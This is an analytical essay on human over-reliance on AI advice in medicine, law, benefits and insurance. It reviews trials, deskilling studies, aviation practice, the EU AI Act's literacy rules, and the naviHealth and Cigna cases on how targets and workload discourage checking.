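More alerts can lead to fewer corrections. Suppose a clinic's software gives 100 alerts a week, 60 of them correct, and staff act on 80% of the correct ones. They fix 48 errors. The clinic then lowers the alert threshold and gets 300 alerts a week, 90 of them correct. If staff grow tired and act on only 40% of the correct ones, they fix 36 errors. These numbers are invented, but they show why a designer can't choose a threshold from the AI's accuracy alone.

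A design that works for one mix of cases may fail for another. More than 99% of women in screening have no breast cancer, and the AI's score separates out the few examinations that deserve a second look well. A benefits office could likewise give a second caseworker only the claims its AI is unsure about, but this works only if the AI is unsure when it is wrong. If it confidently refuses disabled claimants who qualify, their claims would get the least human attention.

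The mix can also change when the software is updated. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of the AI model used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. That is an improvement, but a rule based on a score of 10 no longer selects the same examinations.

General chatbots have no fixed workflow. A solicitor can ask for an answer before thinking, ask again until she likes the reply, or paste in her own conclusion and invite agreement. Even in Everett and colleagues' trial, 6 of the 43 doctors who were meant to answer first didn't follow the procedure in every case, and some pasted in the case without their own answer.

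Yang and Ma propose instructing chatbots to intervene more when users ask about fields they don't know well. In their pilot, the chatbot intervened on 1 of 30 questions in the user's strong fields and on all 30 medical and legal questions, which were outside those fields. But they tested only the chatbot's responses, not whether people made better decisions. The chatbot would also need an accurate description of what the user knows, which users may not give.

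Everett and colleagues built their procedure entirely from written instructions to GPT-4, so a small practice such as a two-partner law firm could copy it cheaply, but keeping it working is harder. Penda had clinical quality and IT teams, a software supplier willing to change its product, and managers who could review results from more than 8,000 checks a day. A GP with one colleague and a receptionist has to accept whatever her supplier provides, so in most small practices the supplier's default settings determine the workflow.

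### What regulators could require

Regulators could prescribe the steps. Germany already does this in breast screening, though not because of AI. A binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently and a group of radiologists to discuss any case that either reader finds suspicious. MASAI's single reading would conflict with that guideline. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading may replace two human readers.

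The EU's AI Act prescribes a workflow only for confirming biometric matches. For other high-risk systems, it lets the provider and deployer decide whether advice comes before or after a person's own judgement. No general law appears to require either order for professional decisions.

Alternatively, a regulator could require evidence that people make better decisions with the tool in its intended workflow. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that tests should compare doctors using AI with doctors working alone, and measure how the tool fits into their work. A test of the AI alone would not have revealed that Penda's staff were ignoring good advice. Regulators can assess complete workflows. For example, the trial of autonomous eye screening met targets set for the US Food and Drug Administration. But AI Consult went through two large studies without needing approval as a medical device,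 because Kenya's regulator decided the tool was outside its remit.

Health services may adopt a workflow without any such requirement. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported mammography screening. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers that MASAI confirms a role for it. Authorities that run or pay for services can therefore influence everyday reliance through what they buy, and could ask suppliers for the same evidence a regulator would.

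Large trials take years, however. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. In PRAIM, Vara updated its software ten times in under two years and changed the AI models three times. A regulator that approved only the version tested in a trial would force professionals to use outdated AI, but approving every later version would mean relying on evidence about a different product.

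A compromise would be to require a trial for substantial workflow changes, such as replacing two readers with one, and a quicker test for each new version of the AI. The supplier could run the new version on stored cases with known outcomes, as the Norwegian researchers did, and adjust the threshold before release. The test would show whether the new version sends the right cases to a second reader, but not whether that reader still pays attention.

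## Training people to use AI advice, and keeping their own skill

Training tries to improve the judgement that a workflow leaves to the person. A second radiologist improves screening only if she can recognise a cancer herself, and Penda's clinical officers rejected a lot of good advice that the software showed them. A course can explain how an AI tool fails, or let people practise on mistakes it has made. Employers can also make sure that staff keep the unaided skill they need to check advice. The GP, for example, would learn that a chatbot can state a wrong dose confidently, work through real answers with wrong doses, and still know without help which antibiotics are dangerous with warfarin.

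### Teaching people how AI fails

Physicians who have taken a long course on AI still follow its mistakes. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

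Physicians who received unchanged AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in three of six cases. The gap was 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points on average.

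This trial shows that people are still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, even when they are free to ignore it. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. No group worked without AI, so it is also unknown whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

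Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) did compare people with and without training, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to mislead. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction on how to use it well. Perhaps the introduction made them more confident in the tool. The introduction was much shorter than the course in Pakistan, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, but an employer shouldn't assume that any course on AI will reduce over-reliance. A course that mainly teaches prompting may increase it.

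### Practising on real mistakes

Older research on automation suggests that people learn more from seeing a tool fail than from hearing that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could. Later, those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

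A run of good advice can also teach people to trust a tool too much. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. No group saw errors early on, so the experiment can't show how much the good start contributed. It does suggest that a reader's own skill gives only limited protection.

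Practice on errors also has limits. In the knee-scan study, the AI still misled clinicians who had seen examples of its mistakes. Training can teach physicians how often a tool is wrong, such as one case in twenty, but not which cases it will get wrong.

A follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to supply that missing information. It gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic-light colour. The researchers derived these case scores from three other language models. The group that saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher. All the physicians had at least ten hours of hands-on training, according to Decentrialz's copy of the trial's registry entry, so the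 trial tested the cues and not the training. It shows that trained physicians could do better with a hint about where to look. But the hint is also AI advice, and a green light on a wrong answer might make physicians less careful than no light would.

The share of wrong advice in the practice cases also matters. If half the advice is wrong, as it was for some of these physicians, a caseworker may learn to distrust a tool that is right 90% of the time. Penda's staff would have needed to practice accepting corrections as much as resisting errors. A course could record people's answers before and after the advice and show them both ratios, so that they learn which way they tend to err. The course would need new examples when the tool changed.

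Medical schools are starting to combine lessons about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Checking AI advice also depends on people's own skill. If regular use of AI erodes that skill, which is called deskilling, each check becomes less likely to catch an error. The most cited evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it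 on others.

Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Examinations were randomly assigned to use AI or not, but all the doctors had been exposed to it, so the comparison is between the periods before and after the software arrived. Other things also changed between those periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations before the software arrived and 1,382 after, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted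 in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. But the study has no record of how long doctors spent looking. The largest falls also came at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop on their own.

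The results for examinations with AI make deskilling a less convincing explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, also below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced, although after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had merely become dependent on the software, they should have done about as well with it as they did before it was introduced. A busier clinic or a change in patients would explain lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

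*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the more detailed measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by looking less intently because they were used to AI assistance. That would harm patients just as much, but a reminder might fix it, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

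### Newer evidence from Norway and elsewhere

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. This time the doctors showed no measurable loss of skill. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was no different from their starting rate after adjustment.

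Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, casts some doubt on this. It followed a centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms, so AI remained in use throughout. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline.

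| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after | 2,356 over three years |
| AI use at the time of the later examinations | On other days | None | In other rooms |
| What counted as success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
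| Result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% and 30.0% | No decline |

The Norwegian study has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. All seven doctors also gained experience during the roughly two-year study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. And because the study excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, it would have missed a decline limited to those. The Polish results fit such a decline, since detection of advanced adenomas held steady there. On the present evidence, AI may make experienced doctors miss a few more small polyps when they work without it, but nobody has shown that it makes them miss the dangerous ones.

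### People who are still learning

The risk is probably greater for people who haven't yet learned the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. They weren't significantly faster. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, some of them with AI at first. After the AI was removed, those who had started with it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had it, and they gave up on more of them.

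These were short experiments, and neither involved doctors or lawyers. The less experienced Norwegian doctors are a counterexample, because they used AI for months and were no worse afterward. One difference may be that a doctor using polyp software still has to steer, search and decide, whereas a chatbot can give a novice the finished answer.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) supports this explanation. It suggests that feedback discouraging people from handing the whole question to AI may preserve what they learn. But people who had such feedback did not end up better than people who had learned without AI. A law firm that wants its trainees to be able to check AI research in five years may therefore have to make them do some of the research themselves, even though AI would do it faster.

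### How aviation keeps skills up

Airlines have faced this problem for decades, because pilots supervise an autopilot for most of a flight but must take over if it fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer turned off, yet the group's hand-eye skills were still mostly intact.

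Their thinking skills had suffered more. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising failed instruments when the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. When they navigated without the flight computer, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. An error that large looks more like a forgotten step than imprecise manual flying. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

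The study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it can't prove that automation caused the problems. But its results are consistent with a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and spot abnormal situations. AI advice mainly replaces this second kind of skill. A solicitor who lets AI find the relevant cases gets less practice in remembering cases, connecting them and noticing what is missing, the skills she would need to catch the AI's omissions.

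The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, and states that every pilot should be "fully capable" of doing so. This guidance isn't binding, but the regulations behind it have required airline pilots since 2019 to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including arrivals and departures on instruments. A captain must also generally pass a proficiency check every 12 months, with a further check or simulator course in between. A pilot who fails can't fly for the airline until he passes.

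The FAA can enforce these rules because it can check compliance without watching pilots at work. An examiner can simulate an engine failure without endangering passengers, and can measure whether the pilot held the right speed and height. The airline must keep records of the checks, and it can't lawfully roster a pilot who hasn't had one. The FAA can verify recent practice just as easily. As Casner and colleagues note, a pilot who hasn't flown for six months may not fly on instruments, a limit that reflects how quickly the mental skills fade.

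Some of this would transfer to other professions. Radiology is the closest fit because hospitals keep scans with known outcomes. Radiologists in Britain's breast-screening programme already read sets of test mammograms through the PERFORMS scheme. A regulator could require a minimum number of unaided readings a year, which the software could count. Benefits offices could build similar tests from old claims settled on appeal. Tests for solicitors would be harder to build because advice on whether to sue often has no agreed right answer.

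Regular practice without AI need not cause many extra mistakes. Suppose the caseworker decides 50 of her 1,000 claims without AI. She gets 80% right alone and 88.5% right with advice, so she would make about four extra mistakes. She could avoid these by writing down her own decision on each of the 50 claims before seeing the software's advice, though this would take some time. An endoscopist can't do this with software that marks polyps while she is still looking.

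### What the EU now requires

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The Act's human oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems, but Article 4 applies to all AI systems, so it covers a law firm that gives its solicitors a general chatbot.

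In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted an amending regulation that replaced this text. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. They don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

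The legislators explain that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones most. They argue that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for organisations "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". That is a reasonable hope for a large hospital, which would bear much of the cost of its doctors' mistakes, but less reasonable for an organisation where other people bear that cost, such as a benefits office that wrongly refuses claims.

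The Commission had originally proposed to drop the duty on organisations and have governments encourage them to train people instead. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities advised keeping the duty, and the final text does so in a weaker form. One argument for the weaker form is that an employer controls the training but not what each person learns from it. The old wording was not strict either, since "to their best extent" already excused an employer who had made a serious effort. National authorities were not due to start enforcing the old wording until August 2026, so nobody will learn what they would have counted as "sufficient".

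The change still matters for over-reliance because, under the old text, an authority could have argued that staff who never caught an obvious error lacked sufficient literacy, whatever courses they had taken. An employer can now answer that it supported them. Deployers of high-risk systems will face a stricter standard once Article 26 applies, but most everyday chatbot use will fall under Article 4 alone.

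### Attendance and ability

Compliance with a training rule is easy to check if the rule requires only attendance. The chair of a law firm's AI subcommittee filed invented quotations, even though the firm presumably had good records of its staff's AI training. Professional bodies are now writing more specific curricula. Pedersen and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published one on using AI safely. But no profession yet seems to require its members to pass a test on telling good AI advice from bad.

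An examiner could run such a test by comparing the answers each candidate gave before and after seeing AI advice. The main difficulty is that the test would need many cases. Suppose a solicitor would resist wrong advice 75% of the time in the long run. On a test with 20 cases of wrong advice, she could easily score anywhere from 11 to 18. A pass mark of 10 would identify people who accept almost any advice, but a pass mark of 15 would fail many competent solicitors through bad luck. A test with only three flawed cases, the number in the Pakistani trial, would provide almost no information about an individual's skill.

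Regulators would also have to decide what passing entitles someone to do, and for how long. A pilot's check remains meaningful for a year because the aircraft stays the same, but a solicitor's research tool may have changed several times by then. Learning to spot cases the old version invented may not help her notice what the new version leaves out.

Even a long, up-to-date test would measure people when they are most alert. A candidate who knows that some of the advice is wrong will look for errors, but she might not do so on a Friday evening, using a tool that has been right for weeks. To learn whether she catches errors then, an employer would have to plant some in her ordinary work.

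## Targets, workload and pay

A solicitor who has learned how her research tool fails still needs time to look for its mistakes. Her firm decides how many matters she handles, what her manager measures and what earns a bonus. Even if the firm makes these decisions without AI in mind, each affects whether checking the tool's advice is worth her while.

The checking condition shows how. A check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. Suppose the AI is wrong about 100 of the caseworker's 1,000 claims, and she would catch 30 of those mistakes if she checked every claim. Each check then has a 3% chance of catching a mistake. If she would give £200 to prevent one, because she cares about claimants and dislikes complaints, a check is worth £6 to her. On a calm day she values the effort of checking at £2, so she checks. The table shows what happens when her employer changes one thing at a time. The figures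 are invented.

| Her working conditions | Value of a check to her | Cost of a check to her | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, fixed salary, no target | £6 | £2 | Yes |
| More claims, so she checks in her own evening | £6 | £8 | No |
| Each departure from the AI costs her £150 with her manager | £1.50 | £2 | No |
| £12 for each claim finished, and a check takes half as long as a claim | £6 | £8 | No |

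The target in the third row works differently from the other two changes. It leaves her plenty of time, but finding a mistake now brings trouble as well as satisfaction. If V is what preventing a mistake is worth to her and T is what a departure costs her, she checks only when

p × d × (V − T) > c

The target also affects when she acts on her doubts. Going by the £200 and £150 figures, she would override the AI only if she thought it at least 75% likely to be wrong.

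The effect of having less time is well documented in work without AI. American patent examiners get less time per application as they rise through certain grades. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were less likely than average to be valid.

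### naviHealth's one per cent

The best-documented case of all three pressures comes from American health insurance, though the software is older and simpler than current AI. naviHealth manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth, the largest such insurer, bought it in 2020. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with six million earlier patients. A case manager runs the tool, gathers the records and recommends more care or an end to payment. A physician employed by naviHealth makes the final decision.

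Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the case managers. They had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the tool's prediction in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 1% target, ten patients with a predicted total of 100 days could stay no more than 101. If a case manager got one of them five extra days, the others would have to leave four days early between them.

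A case manager who gave every patient exactly the right amount of care would still often miss this target. Suppose the tool predicts ten days for each of ten patients and is right on average, but the days each patient needs typically vary by five either side of the prediction. The total would then typically vary by about 16 days either side of 100, so the case manager would exceed 101 days nearly half the time.

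Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. naviHealth fired one of them, Amber Lynch, in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. She blamed the late paperwork on her caseload. Another had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, the higher caseload cuts the time for each patient's records, meetings and calls from about 90 minutes to 60.

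The physicians who made the final decisions were apparently short of time too. When staff complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations for longer care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Several former employees found the tool helpful and objected only to how managers used it.

UnitedHealth rejected the claim that it gave staff incentives to deny care with the tool, and said that medical directors made adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. According to naviHealth, the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. That may be true, but an overall target still gives a case manager a reason to resist each extra day. The pressure had limits, since the case managers covered in one internal presentation drifted above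 the target in the summer of 2023.

### Cigna's batches

Cigna's system, PxDx, is a simple list of which diagnoses justify which tests and procedures. When a claim didn't match the list, the software sent it to a company doctor to refuse. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours. Each month, Cigna sent the doctors a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

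The insurer had as little reason to check as its doctors did. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Even if every appeal succeeded, Cigna would repay an average of about $7 per wrongly refused test, far less than it would cost to have a doctor read the file.

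Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care because the review takes place after treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is relevant here whether or not it is an algorithm, because Cigna's doctors reportedly approved a machine's output without looking at the case.

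### The lawsuits

Neither company has yet had to defend its practice at trial. The families of two patients who died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

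Targets and pay have become evidence in a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017, so that the plaintiffs can compare incentives before and after the tool was introduced. The magistrate judge also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the increase could have come from the tool or from the new management. The public may never see the records, because the discovery materials will stay private, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI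 Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) traces the figure to the complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed refusals that reviewers reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. They probably had stronger cases than most, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the other refusals were wrong.

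By September 2026 the parties were still exchanging evidence. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the families could represent other patients. The Cigna case in California was at a similar stage. Cigna and the two remaining named plaintiffs asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August.

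### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Legislators responded mainly by specifying who must make the decision. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the patient's history, circumstances and doctor's recommendation. An AI tool may not base its determination solely on group data, and regulators may inspect the tool.

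Other states have passed similar laws. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, using independent medical judgement. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so naviHealth's patients depend on Medicare's own rule, which since 2024 has required plans to decide medical necessity on the individual's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient before payment ends.

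But a clinician already made the final decision at both companies, and both cite this in their defence. Many states required a doctor's review well before SB 1120, and California's regulations required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, yet Cigna ran PxDx for more than a decade.

The new laws should make the fastest approvals harder to defend, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But it is much harder to challenge a physician who spends four minutes on a file, knows the predicted discharge date and agrees with it. The laws make her the named decision-maker but do not change her caseload or her manager's target.

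A legal duty can still help by giving the caseworker more at stake. If she bears both the £8 cost of checking and the £150 cost of departing from the AI, she would check only if preventing a mistake were worth about £417 to her, up from £200. A serious threat to her licence could raise her stake that far. But the same law would work with a much smaller threat if her employer removed the target and gave her time to check.

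Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, pays technology companies to review requests for certain treatments. The companies receive a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality, which gives them a financial incentive to refuse requests. A licensed clinician must approve each refusal, the same safeguard as in SB 1120.

### What people have to answer for

Experiments suggest that accountability reduces over-reliance only if people are accountable for the right thing. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors, but those who had to justify something narrower, such as response time, did not show the same improvement. By this logic, naviHealth's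 length-of-stay target and Cigna's scorecards made staff accountable for the wrong things.

Telling experienced professionals that they are accountable may not be enough. In an earlier study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, this made no difference. But pilots who felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. An employer can weaken that feeling more easily than it can create it. Lynch told Ross and Herman that she had come to see herself as "just a moneymaker for this company".

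Motivation also depends on how good the tool is. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, accepted its choices more automatically and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. Some loss of effort makes sense when errors are rare, but these recruiters cut back too far. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

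In a later study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky gave online participants AI predictions about whether statements were true. Participants similarly made less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight. More effort would not have fixed this underweighting, which came mainly from overconfidence in their own judgement.

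There is little direct evidence on paying professionals for accuracy or speed when they use AI. The checking condition suggests that an accuracy bonus would have to raise the value of a check above its cost. When the caseworker's check costs £8, a bonus of £100 for each mistake caught would raise its value from £6 to £9. But to pay the bonus, her employer would have to know which of her departures from the AI's advice were right. It can count finished claims at no cost, which may be why so many employers reward volume.

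### When blame makes people reject good advice

An employer can also push people too far the other way. Suppose the benefits office has been in the newspapers for following a faulty tool. A caseworker who follows wrong advice now faces trouble that she would pay £900 to avoid, while wrongly rejecting good advice costs her only £100. If F and G are these two costs, she protects herself by rejecting the advice unless she thinks the chance that it is right is at least

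F / (F + G) = 900 / (900 + 100) = 90%

The AI is right 90% of the time overall, so she would reject its advice on any claim that looked harder than average. If her manager swapped the two penalties, so that wrong overrides carried the heavier one, she would follow advice that she thought 85% likely to be wrong. Both thresholds come from the manager's penalties rather than from what is best for the claimant.

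Professional tennis offers an example of people avoiding the more embarrassing error. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' calls before and after Hawk-Eye, a camera system, could overrule them. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall, but they became more willing to call balls in, so they made fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, and a public correction makes that obvious. A doctor who expects an inquiry only when she follows wrong AI advice might likewise order a test that the AI correctly advised against.

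### What a regulator could control

Workload limits have a close precedent in American laboratories. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that some laboratories paid staff for each slide they checked for cervical cancer, and that staff who rushed missed cancers. Under a 1988 law, federal rules now bar anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories must record each person's slides and hours, and may not use the maximum as a performance target. Inspectors can enforce these rules without having to assess how attentively staff examined the slides.

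Regulators have also had to adapt the rule to automation. When laboratories adopted imaging systems that direct staff to suspicious parts of a slide, the US Food and Drug Administration advised them to count a slide as half if staff looked only at those parts. A caseload limit for AI-assisted decisions would need similar weights, and regulators would have to revise them as tools changed. The limit would also cost money. If Cigna had to spend two minutes on every refusal, it might hire more doctors, or go back to paying small claims without review. Patients would probably welcome the second, but it would raise premiums.

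A ban on concordance targets, which reward staff for agreeing with a tool, would address naviHealth's reported practice more directly. Federal rules under the Affordable Care Act already forbid many health plans from basing reviewers' hiring, pay or promotion on how likely they are to support a denial of benefits. A regulator could extend the principle to agreement with software. The ban would need careful wording because feedback on disagreement can correct under-reliance. Penda's managers in Kenya improved care partly by showing clinical officers how many AI alerts they had left unresolved. A sensible rule would let managers discuss disagreements with the tool but forbid them to base pay or discipline on how often staff disagree.

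Employers could get round such a ban. An insurer could drop the comparison with the algorithm and instead set a target for average length of stay at the level the algorithm predicts. Managers could also pass on a target by word of mouth. But either evasion would involve thousands of staff, including people willing to talk, as Lynch was, so it would be harder to keep secret than one reviewer's habit of skipping files.

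Protected checking time is the weakest of these measures on its own, because an employer can schedule ten minutes for checking and still expect 40 finished cases a day. A better approach would follow California's law on warehouse quotas. Since 2022, employers have had to give warehouse workers their quotas in writing, and may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks or complying with safety laws. An equivalent rule for insurers would void any quota that left too little time for the review that SB 1120 requires.

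These rules would all be easier to enforce than a rule about how an individual treats AI advice. A regulator can demand to see a caseload report or a bonus scheme, and a single document may govern thousands of decisions. The EU's AI Act may give regulators a basis for demanding these documents, because it requires that overseers have the necessary "support". However, even a well-enforced limit guarantees only the opportunity to check the advice, and a caseworker may spend the extra time on other tasks, such as email.

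Many professionals have no employer to regulate. A legal aid solicitor who runs her own practice chooses her caseload, but if she receives a fixed fee for each case, she earns nothing extra for time spent checking AI advice. The public body that sets the fee therefore influences how much she checks, and could pay separately for the checks it wants her to make.

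## What records, audits and planted errors can reveal, and what stays out of sight

A public body that pays solicitors to check AI advice needs to know whether they check it well. A regulator needs to know this to enforce an oversight duty, and an employer needs to know it to tell whether a training course or a new screen has helped. Most offices don't know how often their staff accept correct AI output or catch incorrect output, although their software records much else.

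### What ordinary records show

| Record | What a manager can learn from it | What she can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the AI tool | Who consulted it, and when | Whether they used the answer |
| Time spent on a file | That some approvals were too fast for anyone to have read the file | Whether a slow approval involved any thought |
| Edits to an AI draft | What the person changed | Whether she checked the rest |
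| Overrides | How often staff departed from the advice | Whether they were right to |
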